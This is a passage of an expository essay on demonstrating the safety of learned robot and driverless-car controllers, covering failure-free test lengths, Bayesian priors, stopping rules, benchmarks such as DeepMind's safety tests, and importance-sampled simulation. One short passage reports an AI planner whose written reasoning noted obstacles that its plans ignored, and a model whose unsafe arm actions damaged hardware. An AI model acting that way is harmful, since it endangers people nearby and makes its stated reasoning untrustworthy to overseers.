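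Projecting reliability from how fast the software improves as engineers remove its faults doesn't get around this problem, because the improvement slows. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the frequent faults first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement of six experimental programs, on the generous assumptions that each handled only one input a minute and that testing ran a thousand times faster than real use. Finding and removing the last fault that kept each program from meeting the aviation target would still have taken between 19 and 66 years.

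Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having claimed that testing stops working beyond a particular number, though people often cite these papers as if they had found one. What testing can show depends on the system, the budget and what else is known about similar systems. They add that faster computers now make it easy to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but the doubt is then whether the simulated surroundings are right and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure.

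The hypothetical hospital robot's target is a thousand times less strict than the aviation target, so running it for 3 million hours would be slow and expensive but possible. The EU's indicative figure for road vehicles, one death per 10 million hours, is harder to demonstrate because it requires 30 million hours without a death, or 1.2 billion kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. When a requirement is too strict to confirm by testing, Littlewood and Strigini see few honest choices. Society can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement at first and openly treat that as a political decision about risk.

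### Counting what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule uses no evidence from before the test. That seems wasteful if engineers have already verified an emergency stop, analysed the design and run the machine on a closed course. Assessors can include such evidence by using Bayesian inference. They state how probable each possible failure rate is before the test (the prior), then update those probabilities with the results.

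When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. An engineer may have good grounds for saying "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this goal", but not for dividing the remaining 10% among all the worse rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars that needs only the statement the engineer can defend. It then uses whichever prior compatible with that statement gives the lowest confidence after the test.

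They worked through the RAND case. Suppose that before road testing an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and thoroughly verified system can always stop it. If the test produces no deaths, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief assigns 90% probability to a car exactly a hundred times safer than a human and 10% to one only just worse than a human. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test must raise them by a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, after which the good car would have a 99% chance of having killed nobody and the bad one a 47% chance. Without the prior, the test would take 275 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident at the start needs 476 million.

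With no failures and 95% confidence required, the calculation comes down to

T = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where p is the limit, ε is the more ambitious goal, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that the machine meets the goal. For the invented hospital robot, suppose the goal is one serious failure per 100 million hours.

| Prior confidence that the invented robot meets the goal | Failure-free robot-hours needed | Years for the fleet of 100 |
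|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0 |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 3.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 15 |
| 10% | 5.2 million | 26 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system meets the safety target needs roughly as much testing as the ordinary zero-failure rule requires, while one who starts at 95% needs none because they already have the required confidence. Moving the starting figure from 90% to 95% removes nearly four years of operation by 100 robots from the test, so this is where a company has the most to gain by being optimistic.

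If the prior is wrong, a shortened test can let through too many unacceptable robots. A robot slightly worse than the limit would have a 47% chance of passing the shortened test of 0.75 million hours, against 5% for the full test. That does little harm if such robots are as rare as the assessor thinks. But suppose only half of the robots given a "90%" prior meet the goal, and the rest are just over the limit. Then only 68% of the robots that pass would be acceptable, although each would be documented as having a 95% chance of being so.

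It's also hard to justify a prior of 90%. A company could cite its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n previous products of a method succeeded, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But each success would mean that an earlier robot met the goal of one serious failure per 100 million hours, and showing that by testing would take 300 million hours per robot without a serious failure. The eight would also need to be similar to the new one in the relevant ways, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no measure of similarity for software. Strong priors are more plausible for a simple safety system than for a learned controller.

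Under Zhao and colleagues' method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a rate below the goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower one. A single death greatly increases the mileage required. In their example, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 3.88 billion miles even with the 90% prior, more than three times as many as a calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. A death would be very unlikely if the car were nearly perfect, so it is strong evidence that the car is not. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a prior that is cautious for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, can be optimistic for another, such as what average rate to expect.

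The method helps regulators most by exposing the assumption behind a short test. A company that wants to stop testing at 0.75 million hours has to state its 90% assumption and justify it.

### When an hour of testing counts for less

All these calculations assume that each hour is an independent trial, but the hours worked by a fleet running one model in one hospital are not independent. Suppose the hospital in the invented example has a 10% chance each year of changing something, such as its uniforms or floor polish, that makes the robots dangerous. A test of 100 robots over 15 years has a 79% chance of including such a change. A test of 1,500 robots collects the same 3 million hours in one year, but has only a 10% chance. Both tests satisfy the formula, but the second is much weaker evidence. A regulator should therefore require a minimum number of sites and seasons as well as a total number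 of hours.

Statisticians have tried to relax the assumption that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that a Bayesian assessor does not need the assumption. Neither approach can show how the robots would perform in a winter they did not work through.

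The rule also assumes that test conditions match those of later use, including how often each situation arises. When they differ, companies tend to count the old evidence in full and sceptics tend to discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a value in between. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and its assessor is 90% confident that it will be no less safe in spring and summer, because bad combinations of weather, light and traffic are rarer then. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Most of the evidence's weight is lost even though the change is for the better, and the share lost grows as winter evidence accumulates. The method does not cover a move to harder conditions, because it starts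 from the belief that the new conditions are no worse.

Lastly, somebody has to notice and record the failures. If a hospital records only half of the serious failures its robots contribute to, 3 million hours with no recorded failures support a limit of two per million hours, not one. Missing detail can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail either by braking unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They found that if the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor who tries to handle the gap cautiously may still be dangerously overconfident.

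### Stopping when the results look good

A company watching its own test will be tempted to choose when it ends. It could stop as soon as the observed failure rate is below the limit, but a single hour without failures would meet that condition, because the observed rate would be zero. Asking for an extension is more respectable but also weakens the test. Suppose the hospital planned 3 million hours with no failures, one occurs, and the company proposes to continue to 4.74 million, the correct length for a test that tolerates one. Either length is valid if the company commits to it beforehand, but trying one and then the other gives a bad robot two chances to pass. A robot with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and a further extension after a second failure would raise that to 9.4%.

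Under the ordinary rules, Betschinske and colleagues say, the company must start a new test. The alternative is a sequential method, which allows for repeated looks at the data from the start. The best-known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. In a simple version for the invented robot, the assessor compares two failure rates, the limit and one-tenth of the limit, and tracks how many times likelier the results are under the lower rate. The robot passes when that ratio reaches 20. Without failures, this takes 3.3 million hours, slightly longer than the fixed test, and each serious failure adds about 2.6 million. But the chance of passing a robot whose failure rate is at the limit stays at or below 5%, no matter how often anyone looks at the data.

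Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for testing driver-assistance systems, which set one of the two rates at the acceptable level and the other at a worse one. The test was then used to tell barely acceptable systems from bad ones, and it could be much shorter, but it no longer guaranteed that bad systems would rarely pass. They add that Bayesian methods do not remove the problem if the regulator wants a guaranteed limit on false passes, although statisticians disagree about how much early stopping affects these methods otherwise. A regulator should have the company register its stopping rule before the test begins, as medical researchers do for drug trials.

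### Does an update reset the count?

Fifteen years is far longer than any company will go without updating a learned controller. If the maker of the invented robot released a new model every month, each version would accumulate under 17,000 hours of work. A month without serious failures would only bound that version's failure rate at 180 per million hours. If every update reset the count, the maker could not come close to showing that any version met the limit.

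The case for a full reset is that nobody can know the most damage a bad change could do. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about repairs to ordinary software, where a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. A long history of improvement doesn't rule this out, because it covers only earlier changes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted several models of improving reliability to 51 months of Waymo's test data and found them useful for planning, but not for safety claims. If the latest update had made the cars much worse, the models would not have reflected it until the next failure.

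Discarding all the old evidence seems excessive too, when most of the machine is the same. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case in the 2020 paper. For example, a company might release a new version of a car after the old one has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
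| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did from scratch. This seemingly absurd result arises because the old version started with a 90% prior of its own, whereas the assessor has only this comparison to go on for the new one. If the engineers can justify a 90% prior for the new version too, they should do so and assess it from scratch.

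Much therefore depends on whether anyone can be 99% sure that an update is harmless. That confidence may be reasonable for a corrected map or a lower speed limit, but it is doubtful for a retrained network, where a change meant for one behaviour can alter others. A company can reduce the doubt by running the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and examining every case where their commands differ. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which concerns chatbots and similar services, recommends that every reliability claim name the version and conditions it covers and the changes that would trigger a new assessment. Regulators could require the same for machines, with the list of triggers agreed before approval.

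The rule also should not penalize repairs. Suppose the test plan for the invented robot tolerates one serious failure, and one happens after ten years. If the company leaves the robot as it is, it needs just under 14 more years without another failure. If it fixes the cause and the count resets to zero, it needs at least 15. Resetting the count automatically would therefore give the company a reason to leave a known danger in place. It would be better for the regulator to order the repair, keep the old hours as evidence about everything the repair did not touch, and restrict the new version to fewer robots or easier wards until it has some operating hours of its own.

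## Which measurements show that a robot will cope outside the test site?

Serious failures are too rare to measure in a trial of reasonable length, so regulators also need data they can collect within days or weeks. Robot makers already produce figures such as success rates, interventions per hour and scores on safety benchmarks. Each leaves out something that matters in a hospital, and many published trials are too small to support the percentages they report.

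### How failures end

Suppose ten of the invented hospital robots each carry out 50 tasks in an eight-hour day. At a success rate of 99%, five of the 500 tasks fail every day, or one for every 16 hours that a robot works. The success rate is the same whether all five failures leave a robot standing still in a corridor, which wastes some staff time, or one of them spills hot tea in a patient's lap, which would probably lead the hospital to withdraw the robots.

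A robot can also complete a task unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated robots against formal safety rules. Controllers that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. In a set of household tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. Breaking a rule does not necessarily injure anyone, and these rates depend on how strictly the researchers wrote the rules, but a regulator who saw only the success rates would miss all of these violations.

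*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) sorts every run into one of four groups: completed safely, completed unsafely, failed safely and failed unsafely. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models tested at planning a robot's tasks, but 41% of its runs were completed unsafely. In the robot-arm tests, many failed runs were also unsafe, because the controllers kept going after something had gone wrong.

It also helps to record what the robot does during a task, as well as whether it succeeds. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that dropped a milk jug short of a bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake, but still completed the task. A hospital robot that picked up the wrong object might take another patient's medicine.

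### Interventions, breakdowns and near misses

The number of interventions per hour depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. A good robot with a nervous supervisor can have a higher rate than a bad robot with a relaxed one. A company can also lower the rate by giving the robot less help, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that withholding necessary assistance can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished. An intervention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions that the supervisors followed.

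*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reports that AutoEval, a system that runs and scores robot trials automatically, completed about 850 trials with a small robot arm in 24 hours, with three interventions and regular pauses for cooling. That is one intervention every eight hours on average, but with so few interventions, the true average could be anywhere from about 3 to 39 hours. The arm also worked at a fixed test station, where the system could score a failed attempt and reset the scene without calling anyone. The arm could therefore fail often and still need few interventions, so its intervention rate does not show how often a nurse would have to step in on a ward.

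The average time between failures depends on which hours the company counts. If a robot spends half its day on a charger, including those hours doubles the figure. An average can also hide one bad machine. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots has 200 task failures in 200,000 hours of work, an average of one per 1,000 hours. One robot with a bent camera mount could account for half of them. That robot would fail every 20 hours, while the others would fail about every 2,000.

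Near misses are more common than injuries, so a trial can measure their rate sooner. The maker has to define them beforehand, for example as any moment when the robot's arm moves above a certain speed within 20 centimetres of a person. A hundred such events would be enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within about 20%. To predict injuries from that rate, a regulator would still need evidence that the ratio of injuries to near misses stays the same.

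At least during trials, a ceiling camera or another sensor separate from the robot should record near misses. If the robot fails to detect a patient's hand, its own log will contain no near miss with that hand, and these are the encounters a regulator most needs to know about.

Weighting injuries by severity makes a fracture count for more than a bruise, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose one robot causes 200 bruises per million hours, and another causes 20 bruises and one fracture in the same time. If a fracture counts as 100 bruises, the second robot ranks as safer, with a score of 120 against 200. If a fracture counts as 1,000 bruises, the second robot scores 1,020 and ranks as much worse. Reporting the number of injuries at each level of severity avoids this problem, and anyone who wants a single total can choose their own weights.

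### What a perfect score in a small trial proves

The zero-failure rule has a counterpart for trials that either succeed or fail. A robot that succeeds with probability p has a pⁿ chance of succeeding in all of n independent trials, so after a perfect score the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/n). For 20 successes in 20 trials, the bound is 86%. Research papers often report two-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end and so lower the bound to 83%. A regulator who only wants to know how low the success rate might be can use the one-sided bound.

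| Perfect score | Lower bound, two-sided | Lower bound, one-sided | Failures a day still possible at 500 tasks (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 63% | 69% | 156 |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 86% | 70 |
| 50 of 50 | 93% | 94% | 29 |
| 100 of 100 | 96% | 97% | 15 |
| 299 of 299 | 98.8% | 99% | 5 |

A claim of 99% success therefore requires 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if the plan allows one failure. Testing on that scale is rare. Abuelsamen examined 113 papers on learned control of robot hands, of which 89 reported experiments on physical robots. Nineteen of the 89 did not give the number of trials. Among papers that stated the number of trials per task or condition, the most common number was ten.

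Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical trained a system called SRT-H to control a surgical robot that a surgeon normally operates by hand. It learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people performing part of a gallbladder removal on pig tissue. Every three seconds, one model uses the latest camera images to choose the next step or a correction, in words, and a second model turns those words into movements. *SRT-H* (Finn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system succeeded on all eight gallbladders in its test without human intervention.

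Eight successes in eight operations give a one-sided lower bound of 69% on the success rate, so the true failure rate could still be nearly one in three. Counting individual steps instead adds no evidence about whole operations. The system completed 17 steps on each gallbladder, or 136 in all, which gives a lower bound of 97.8% for a single step. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 steps do, and 0.978 to the 17th power is again 0.69.

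The test also covered only part of what a surgeon does. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the experiment from deeplearning.ai, reports that the system did the clipping and cutting, while people loaded new clips and changed its tools. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. These limits matter more than the size of the trial, because even a thousand successes on organs like these would not show how SRT-H copes with a bleeding patient. The experiment does show that a learned controller can complete a long and delicate procedure and recover from its own mistakes.

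### Telling two controllers apart

Developers often want to know whether a new controller is better than the old one, and a regulator has the same question after an update. This takes more trials than measuring a single success rate, because both results are uncertain. A standard formula for the number of independent trials of each controller is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

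where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. It gives a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 60% from 70% takes 356 trials of each controller. Telling 50% from 70% takes 93.

Pairing the trials reduces the number needed. The testers put the cup in the same place for both controllers, often by laying a photograph of the first set-up over the live camera image, and then compare the outcomes. If the two controllers get different results at 30% of the starting positions, Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs (114 trials) are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 70% one, compared with 186 trials without pairing.

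Careful laboratories also try to keep testers' expectations from affecting the results. According to Abuelsamen, testers at the Toyota Research Institute run 50 physical trials for each combination of task, controller and condition. The controllers run in random order, and the testers don't know which one is running. Without such measures, a tester might place a cup where it helps the controller they favor, or run one controller in the morning and the other after the gripper has worn. The institute's researchers warn that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Fifty trials are a clear improvement on ten, but on a single task they are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more.

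RoboArena tests robot controllers at seven institutions. Its evaluators compare two controllers at a time without knowing which is which, and they have made hundreds of these comparisons. The tests cover a variety of rooms, objects and testers that one laboratory could hardly reproduce. But Abuelsamen points out that RoboArena reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each controller. Its results also only rank controllers against one another, so even the top-ranked controller may be unsuitable.

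Sequential tests can save trials here too. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses partial progress as well as success. The evaluator gives each trial a score r between 0 and 1 and keeps a running measure of the evidence for the new controller, starting at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each controller, the evaluator multiplies this measure by 1 + ξ(r_new − r_old), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier results. As in Wald's test, the evaluator stops when the measure reaches 20, which keeps the chance of wrongly preferring the new controller to at most 5%.

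For example, if ξ stays at 0.5 and the new controller always scores half a point more, the total grows by a quarter with each pair and passes 20 after 14 pairs. On data from over 4,500 physical trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential test that recorded only success or failure.

Progress scores are less suitable for deciding whether a robot is good enough. A controller that always gets 90% of the way through a task scores 0.9, while one that finishes half its tasks and doesn't start the others scores 0.5. The first controller scores higher even though it never finishes a task and may leave a patient holding a cup that the robot has only partly released. A regulator can use a progress score to check whether an update has made the robot worse, but approval also requires counts of how the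 tasks ended.

### Why new objects count for more than new trials

All these sample sizes assume independent trials. Repeated attempts with the same object are not independent, because a robot that cannot grip one particular cup will fail with it again and again. If testers try m objects k times each, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts with the same object, the results carry about as much information about new objects as

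mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Suppose ρ is 0.3, an invented but plausible value. A thousand trials with ten objects are then worth about 33 independent ones, and more trials with the same ten objects would add almost nothing. A thousand trials with 100 objects are worth about 270.

Abuelsamen estimates that it takes tests on about 93 objects to measure a robot's success rate on new objects to within ten percentage points. With 20 objects, the margin of error is about 20 points, even with five attempts at each. Of the 113 papers in the survey, 40 state how many unfamiliar objects they used, and half of those papers used ten or fewer.

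The same reasoning applies to places. A million deliveries in one hospital are good evidence about that hospital but not about others. If a robot works well in three out of three randomly chosen hospitals, the lower bound on the share of similar hospitals in which it would work well is 37%. It would have to work well in 29 out of 29 to support a claim of 90%. In practice, makers choose test hospitals that are nearby and enthusiastic, which weakens the evidence further.

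### Performance in the worst conditions

An average success rate can hide conditions in which a robot performs badly. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind announced in July, converts images and instructions into movements for humanoids and two-armed robots (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) collects the success rates that DeepMind measured in its own tests. With a five-fingered hand, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The 49% average for the five tasks with that hand doesn't show this difference. With another hand, the same model picked up objects from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time.

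Changes in the surroundings can have similar effects, especially in combination. In the Colosseum benchmark, which Abuelsamen summarises, success rates fell by a third to a half when testers changed one factor, such as the lighting or an object's colour, and by more than three quarters when they changed every factor at once. In another benchmark, the controller that did best under normal conditions no longer did best when testers made several changes together. A regulator that tests one change at a time could therefore approve a robot that copes poorly with several at once.

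The worst result in a set of small trials is partly bad luck. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time in each of ten conditions, tested 20 times in each, has a 60% chance of scoring 65% or lower in at least one. Small trials can also miss real harm. When a success rate drops from 50% to 30% after a change, 40 trials in each condition are too few to show that the change did any harm. Abuelsamen recommends 40 trials per condition to find the most doubtful conditions, and 101 in the normal condition and in each changed one before claiming that a particular change caused such a drop. The final figure for the worst condition should come from the second set of trials, because chance partly determined which condition did worst in the first.

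### Recognising the limits

A robot that stops and asks for help before it fails is much safer than one that carries on, even if both have the same success rate. The two errors that matter are failing without asking for help and asking when help isn't needed. Suppose the invented robots ask for help on 50 of their 500 daily tasks, including four of the five that would otherwise fail. Only one failure a day then comes without warning, but staff answer 46 unnecessary requests. A robot that asked for help on every task would never fail without warning, but it would be impractical. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends judging requests for help together with the response time and the burden on people.

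Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a robot will cope outside the test site. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planning model in SRT-H was 95% accurate at judging whether a correction was necessary and 70% accurate at choosing the right one from 18 kinds. If only 5% of the moments had needed a correction, a model that never signalled one would also have been 95% accurate. The share of necessary corrections that the model missed would be more informative.

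DeepMind tests whether Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model that gives instructions to a separate controller, can judge from video how far a task has progressed. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model chose the correct level out of five 57.4% of the time, more often than the competing models. A planner that often misjudges its progress will sometimes move on too early, for instance by telling the controller to let go of a cup before the patient has gripped it.

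### What DeepMind's safety tests measure

DeepMind evaluated safety using one benchmark that tests whether the planner respects the physical constraints it is given and another that tests whether it detects people nearby. Utomo lists the results.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, its predecessor | 47.2% | 51.1% |
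| Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 2's predecessor was only four months old and DeepMind had built it for robots, but it did worse than two general-purpose models. Hansen and Xu add that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear.

DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test models' judgement about danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models understand, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee. Its scenes are generated images and videos, so no robot moves. The newer ASIMOV-Agentic tests a planner that directs a robot's controller. Parada says it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain.

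A robot that works near people needs these abilities, but a good score doesn't guarantee a low injury rate. For example, the planner may recognise a danger and still act badly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that mentioned the obstacles in its way in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. The survey also describes physical tests in which a leading general-purpose model directly controlled a robot arm. The researchers halted the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

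The controller that carries out the planner's instructions also matters. According to Utomo, in DeepMind's tests of how well ER 2 directs a robot through its tasks, ER 2 scored 74% when a person operated the robot remotely and 60% when a learned controller did. The person could presumably make up for vague instructions and bad grasps. A score for the planner alone would not show this difference.

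The scores also combine errors with very different consequences. Suppose a planner judges 100 times whether anyone is within a metre of the robot, and it is right 93 times. The seven errors could all be false alarms, which only waste time, or they could all be missed people, in which case the robot keeps moving beside them. Even a missed person may not be hurt, since the arm may be slow, be far enough away or have a force limit.

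To show that such a benchmark predicts harm, researchers would have to have planners with different scores control the same robots, count dangerous contacts per hour, and check whether the lower-scoring planners caused more of them. Without such a study, a regulator could reasonably reject a planner for a low score, but not approve one for a high score. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the stopping function in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

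### A minimum reporting set for the hospital robot

Ando proposes that makers publish "deployment-evidence cards" with the evidence that a robot is ready for a particular place. For the invented hospital robot, the card should contain at least the following, as raw counts for each task and condition.

| Measurement | What the maker should report |
|---|---|
| Task outcomes | Tasks completed safely, completed unsafely, failed safely and failed unsafely |
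| Interventions | Number per 100 working hours, the reason for each, and the instructions to supervisors |
| Failures | Working hours between failures for each robot, and how each failure ended |
| Near misses | Events that meet a definition set beforehand, recorded by sensors separate from the robot |
| Injuries | Number at each level of severity |
| Requests for help | Failures with and without a request, needless requests, and staff response times |
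| Worst condition | Success rate and confidence bound from a second set of trials |

The maker should also deliberately change the lighting, objects, people and layout. To claim 99% success under each change, the hospital needs 299 trials without a failure, but what counts as a trial varies.

The robot can repeat the same deliveries to test lighting, because the claim concerns particular conditions, such as night lights, low sun through a window and a flickering tube. Testing those three conditions takes 897 trials. If each trial takes five minutes, ten robots could finish them all in a working day.

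For objects, the hospital should pick 299 different items at random from its stores, excluding any the model has trained on, and let the robot try each once. For people, it needs 299 different volunteers, with a supervisor holding the emergency stop. Groups at particular risk need their own count. If only ten of the volunteers use wheelchairs, the strongest claim a perfect score can support is that the robot succeeds with wheelchair users at least 74% of the time. Some trials should also combine the changes, for example an unfamiliar cup and a patient in a wheelchair under night lights.

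The hospital cannot sample changes in layout in this way, because no trial will include 299 wards. The regulator should approve the robot only for the wards where it has passed the tests, and require new trials before it works in another ward or after builders rearrange an approved one.

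## Can simulation replace real-world trials?

A hospital cannot try out its robot in 299 real wards, but engineers can simulate that many. A simulator generates the machine's sensor readings, feeds them to the learned controller, and computes how the machine and its surroundings would move in response. Nobody gets hurt, thousands of tests can run at once, and engineers can replay a dangerous moment as often as they like.

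Simulation results are only as good as the simulator's models of sensors, objects and people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the mismatch between simulated and real driving, and distinguishes two ways it misleads testers. A simulator that is easier than real driving gives false confidence, because the machine passes in simulation and fails in reality. Faults in the simulator cause false alarms, and engineers waste time on failures that never occur on the road. How much either error matters depends on what the tester uses the simulator for.

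### Covering, searching and counting

One use of simulation is to test a machine in many different situations. Zheng and colleagues want testers to measure coverage by the objects, spatial relations, interactions and conditions in the tests, because the number of scenarios alone means little. Suppose the invented hospital robot's surroundings vary in ten ways, such as lighting, floor and type of bed, with four options each. There are over a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of options. Testers can therefore look for problems that arise when two things change at once without simulating every combination. However, coverage is measured against a list that somebody wrote, so if the list omits bed rails, the tests can reach full coverage without including any.

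Testers can also search for failures directly. A program changes a scenario a little at a time, perhaps by making the patient reach earlier or the cup heavier, and keeps the changes that bring the arm closer to hitting someone. If engineers can reproduce a failure found this way on the real robot, they have found a defect, however rarely it would occur. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the search may have been poor or the simulator may be unable to produce the failure.

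Estimating a failure rate, unlike either of these uses, requires the simulated world to contain each situation as often as the real one does. If a search produces 40 collisions in 1,000 scenarios, the robot does not have a 4% collision rate, because the program picked those scenarios for being dangerous. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, makes the same objection to computing crash rates from any predefined set of scenarios. The tester needs either a simulator that produces situations at their real-world frequencies or an exact record of how far the simulator's frequencies differ from those.

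### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Simulating dangerous situations at their natural frequency takes many runs because almost every run is uneventful. For an event that happens once in 1,000 runs, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating its probability to within 1% takes about ten million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur and giving each one less weight in the estimate.

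Suppose that in the invented hospital a patient suddenly reaches into the path of the robot's arm in one of every 1,000 handovers, and that the arm hits the patient's hand in 2% of those cases. The tester knows the first figure and wants to estimate how often the arm hits someone. In plain simulation, 100,000 handovers would contain about 100 sudden reaches and two hits, too few for a useful estimate. The tester therefore makes the simulated patient reach in half of all handovers, 500 times the real rate. To correct for this, the tester weights each hit by the real probability of a reach divided by the simulated one, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

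| Invented example | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated handovers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sudden reaches | 100 | 50,000 |
| Hits | 2 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each hit | 1 | 0.002 |
| Weighted hits | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated rate | 2 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 |

Both columns give the same answer, but the typical error is about 70% with two hits and 3% with 1,000. Plain simulation would need 50 million handovers to be as precise. In general, if p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, the estimate from N runs is

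(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in a hit.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains that this estimate is unbiased and that a perfect choice of q would eliminate its random error. But that choice requires already knowing the answer, so testers have to guess which situations are dangerous.

Importance sampling can miss dangers if the tester guesses wrong about which situations cause failures. In the example, even if none of the 50,000 handovers without a sudden reach ended in a hit, the zero-failure rule means that such hits could still occur in up to 6 of every 100,000 handovers. That is three times the rate the tester measured precisely. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for the dangers the tester anticipated, but the tester still needs a large number of ordinary runs to find the others.

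### How a wrong frequency spoils the answer

The weight depends on an estimate of how often sudden reaches really happen, so any error in that estimate carries over into the result. If confused patients on a geriatric ward reach for the arm in one of every 100 handovers, each hit should count for 0.02, and the true rate is 20 per 100,000. The tester's estimate is then ten times too low, and the tester could not discover this from the simulated results. More runs would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

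The hospital could watch real handovers to estimate how often sudden reaches happen, but ten in 10,000 handovers would be compatible with a true frequency of anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The rate of hits could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 3.7 per 100,000 handovers, even if the simulation had perfect physics and unlimited runs. Patients may also behave differently with a robot than they did with a porter.

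Driving simulators have made much larger errors of this kind. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, fitted a model of driver behaviour to recordings of real traffic. The model predicts each car's next acceleration and adds a random deviation, which such models usually draw from a bell curve. The bell curve described ordinary driving adequately, but across their datasets extreme deviations were on average about 70,000 times as common as it predicted. When they used the bell curve to simulate 35.3 million miles of human driving, there were no crashes, whereas the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced around 70.

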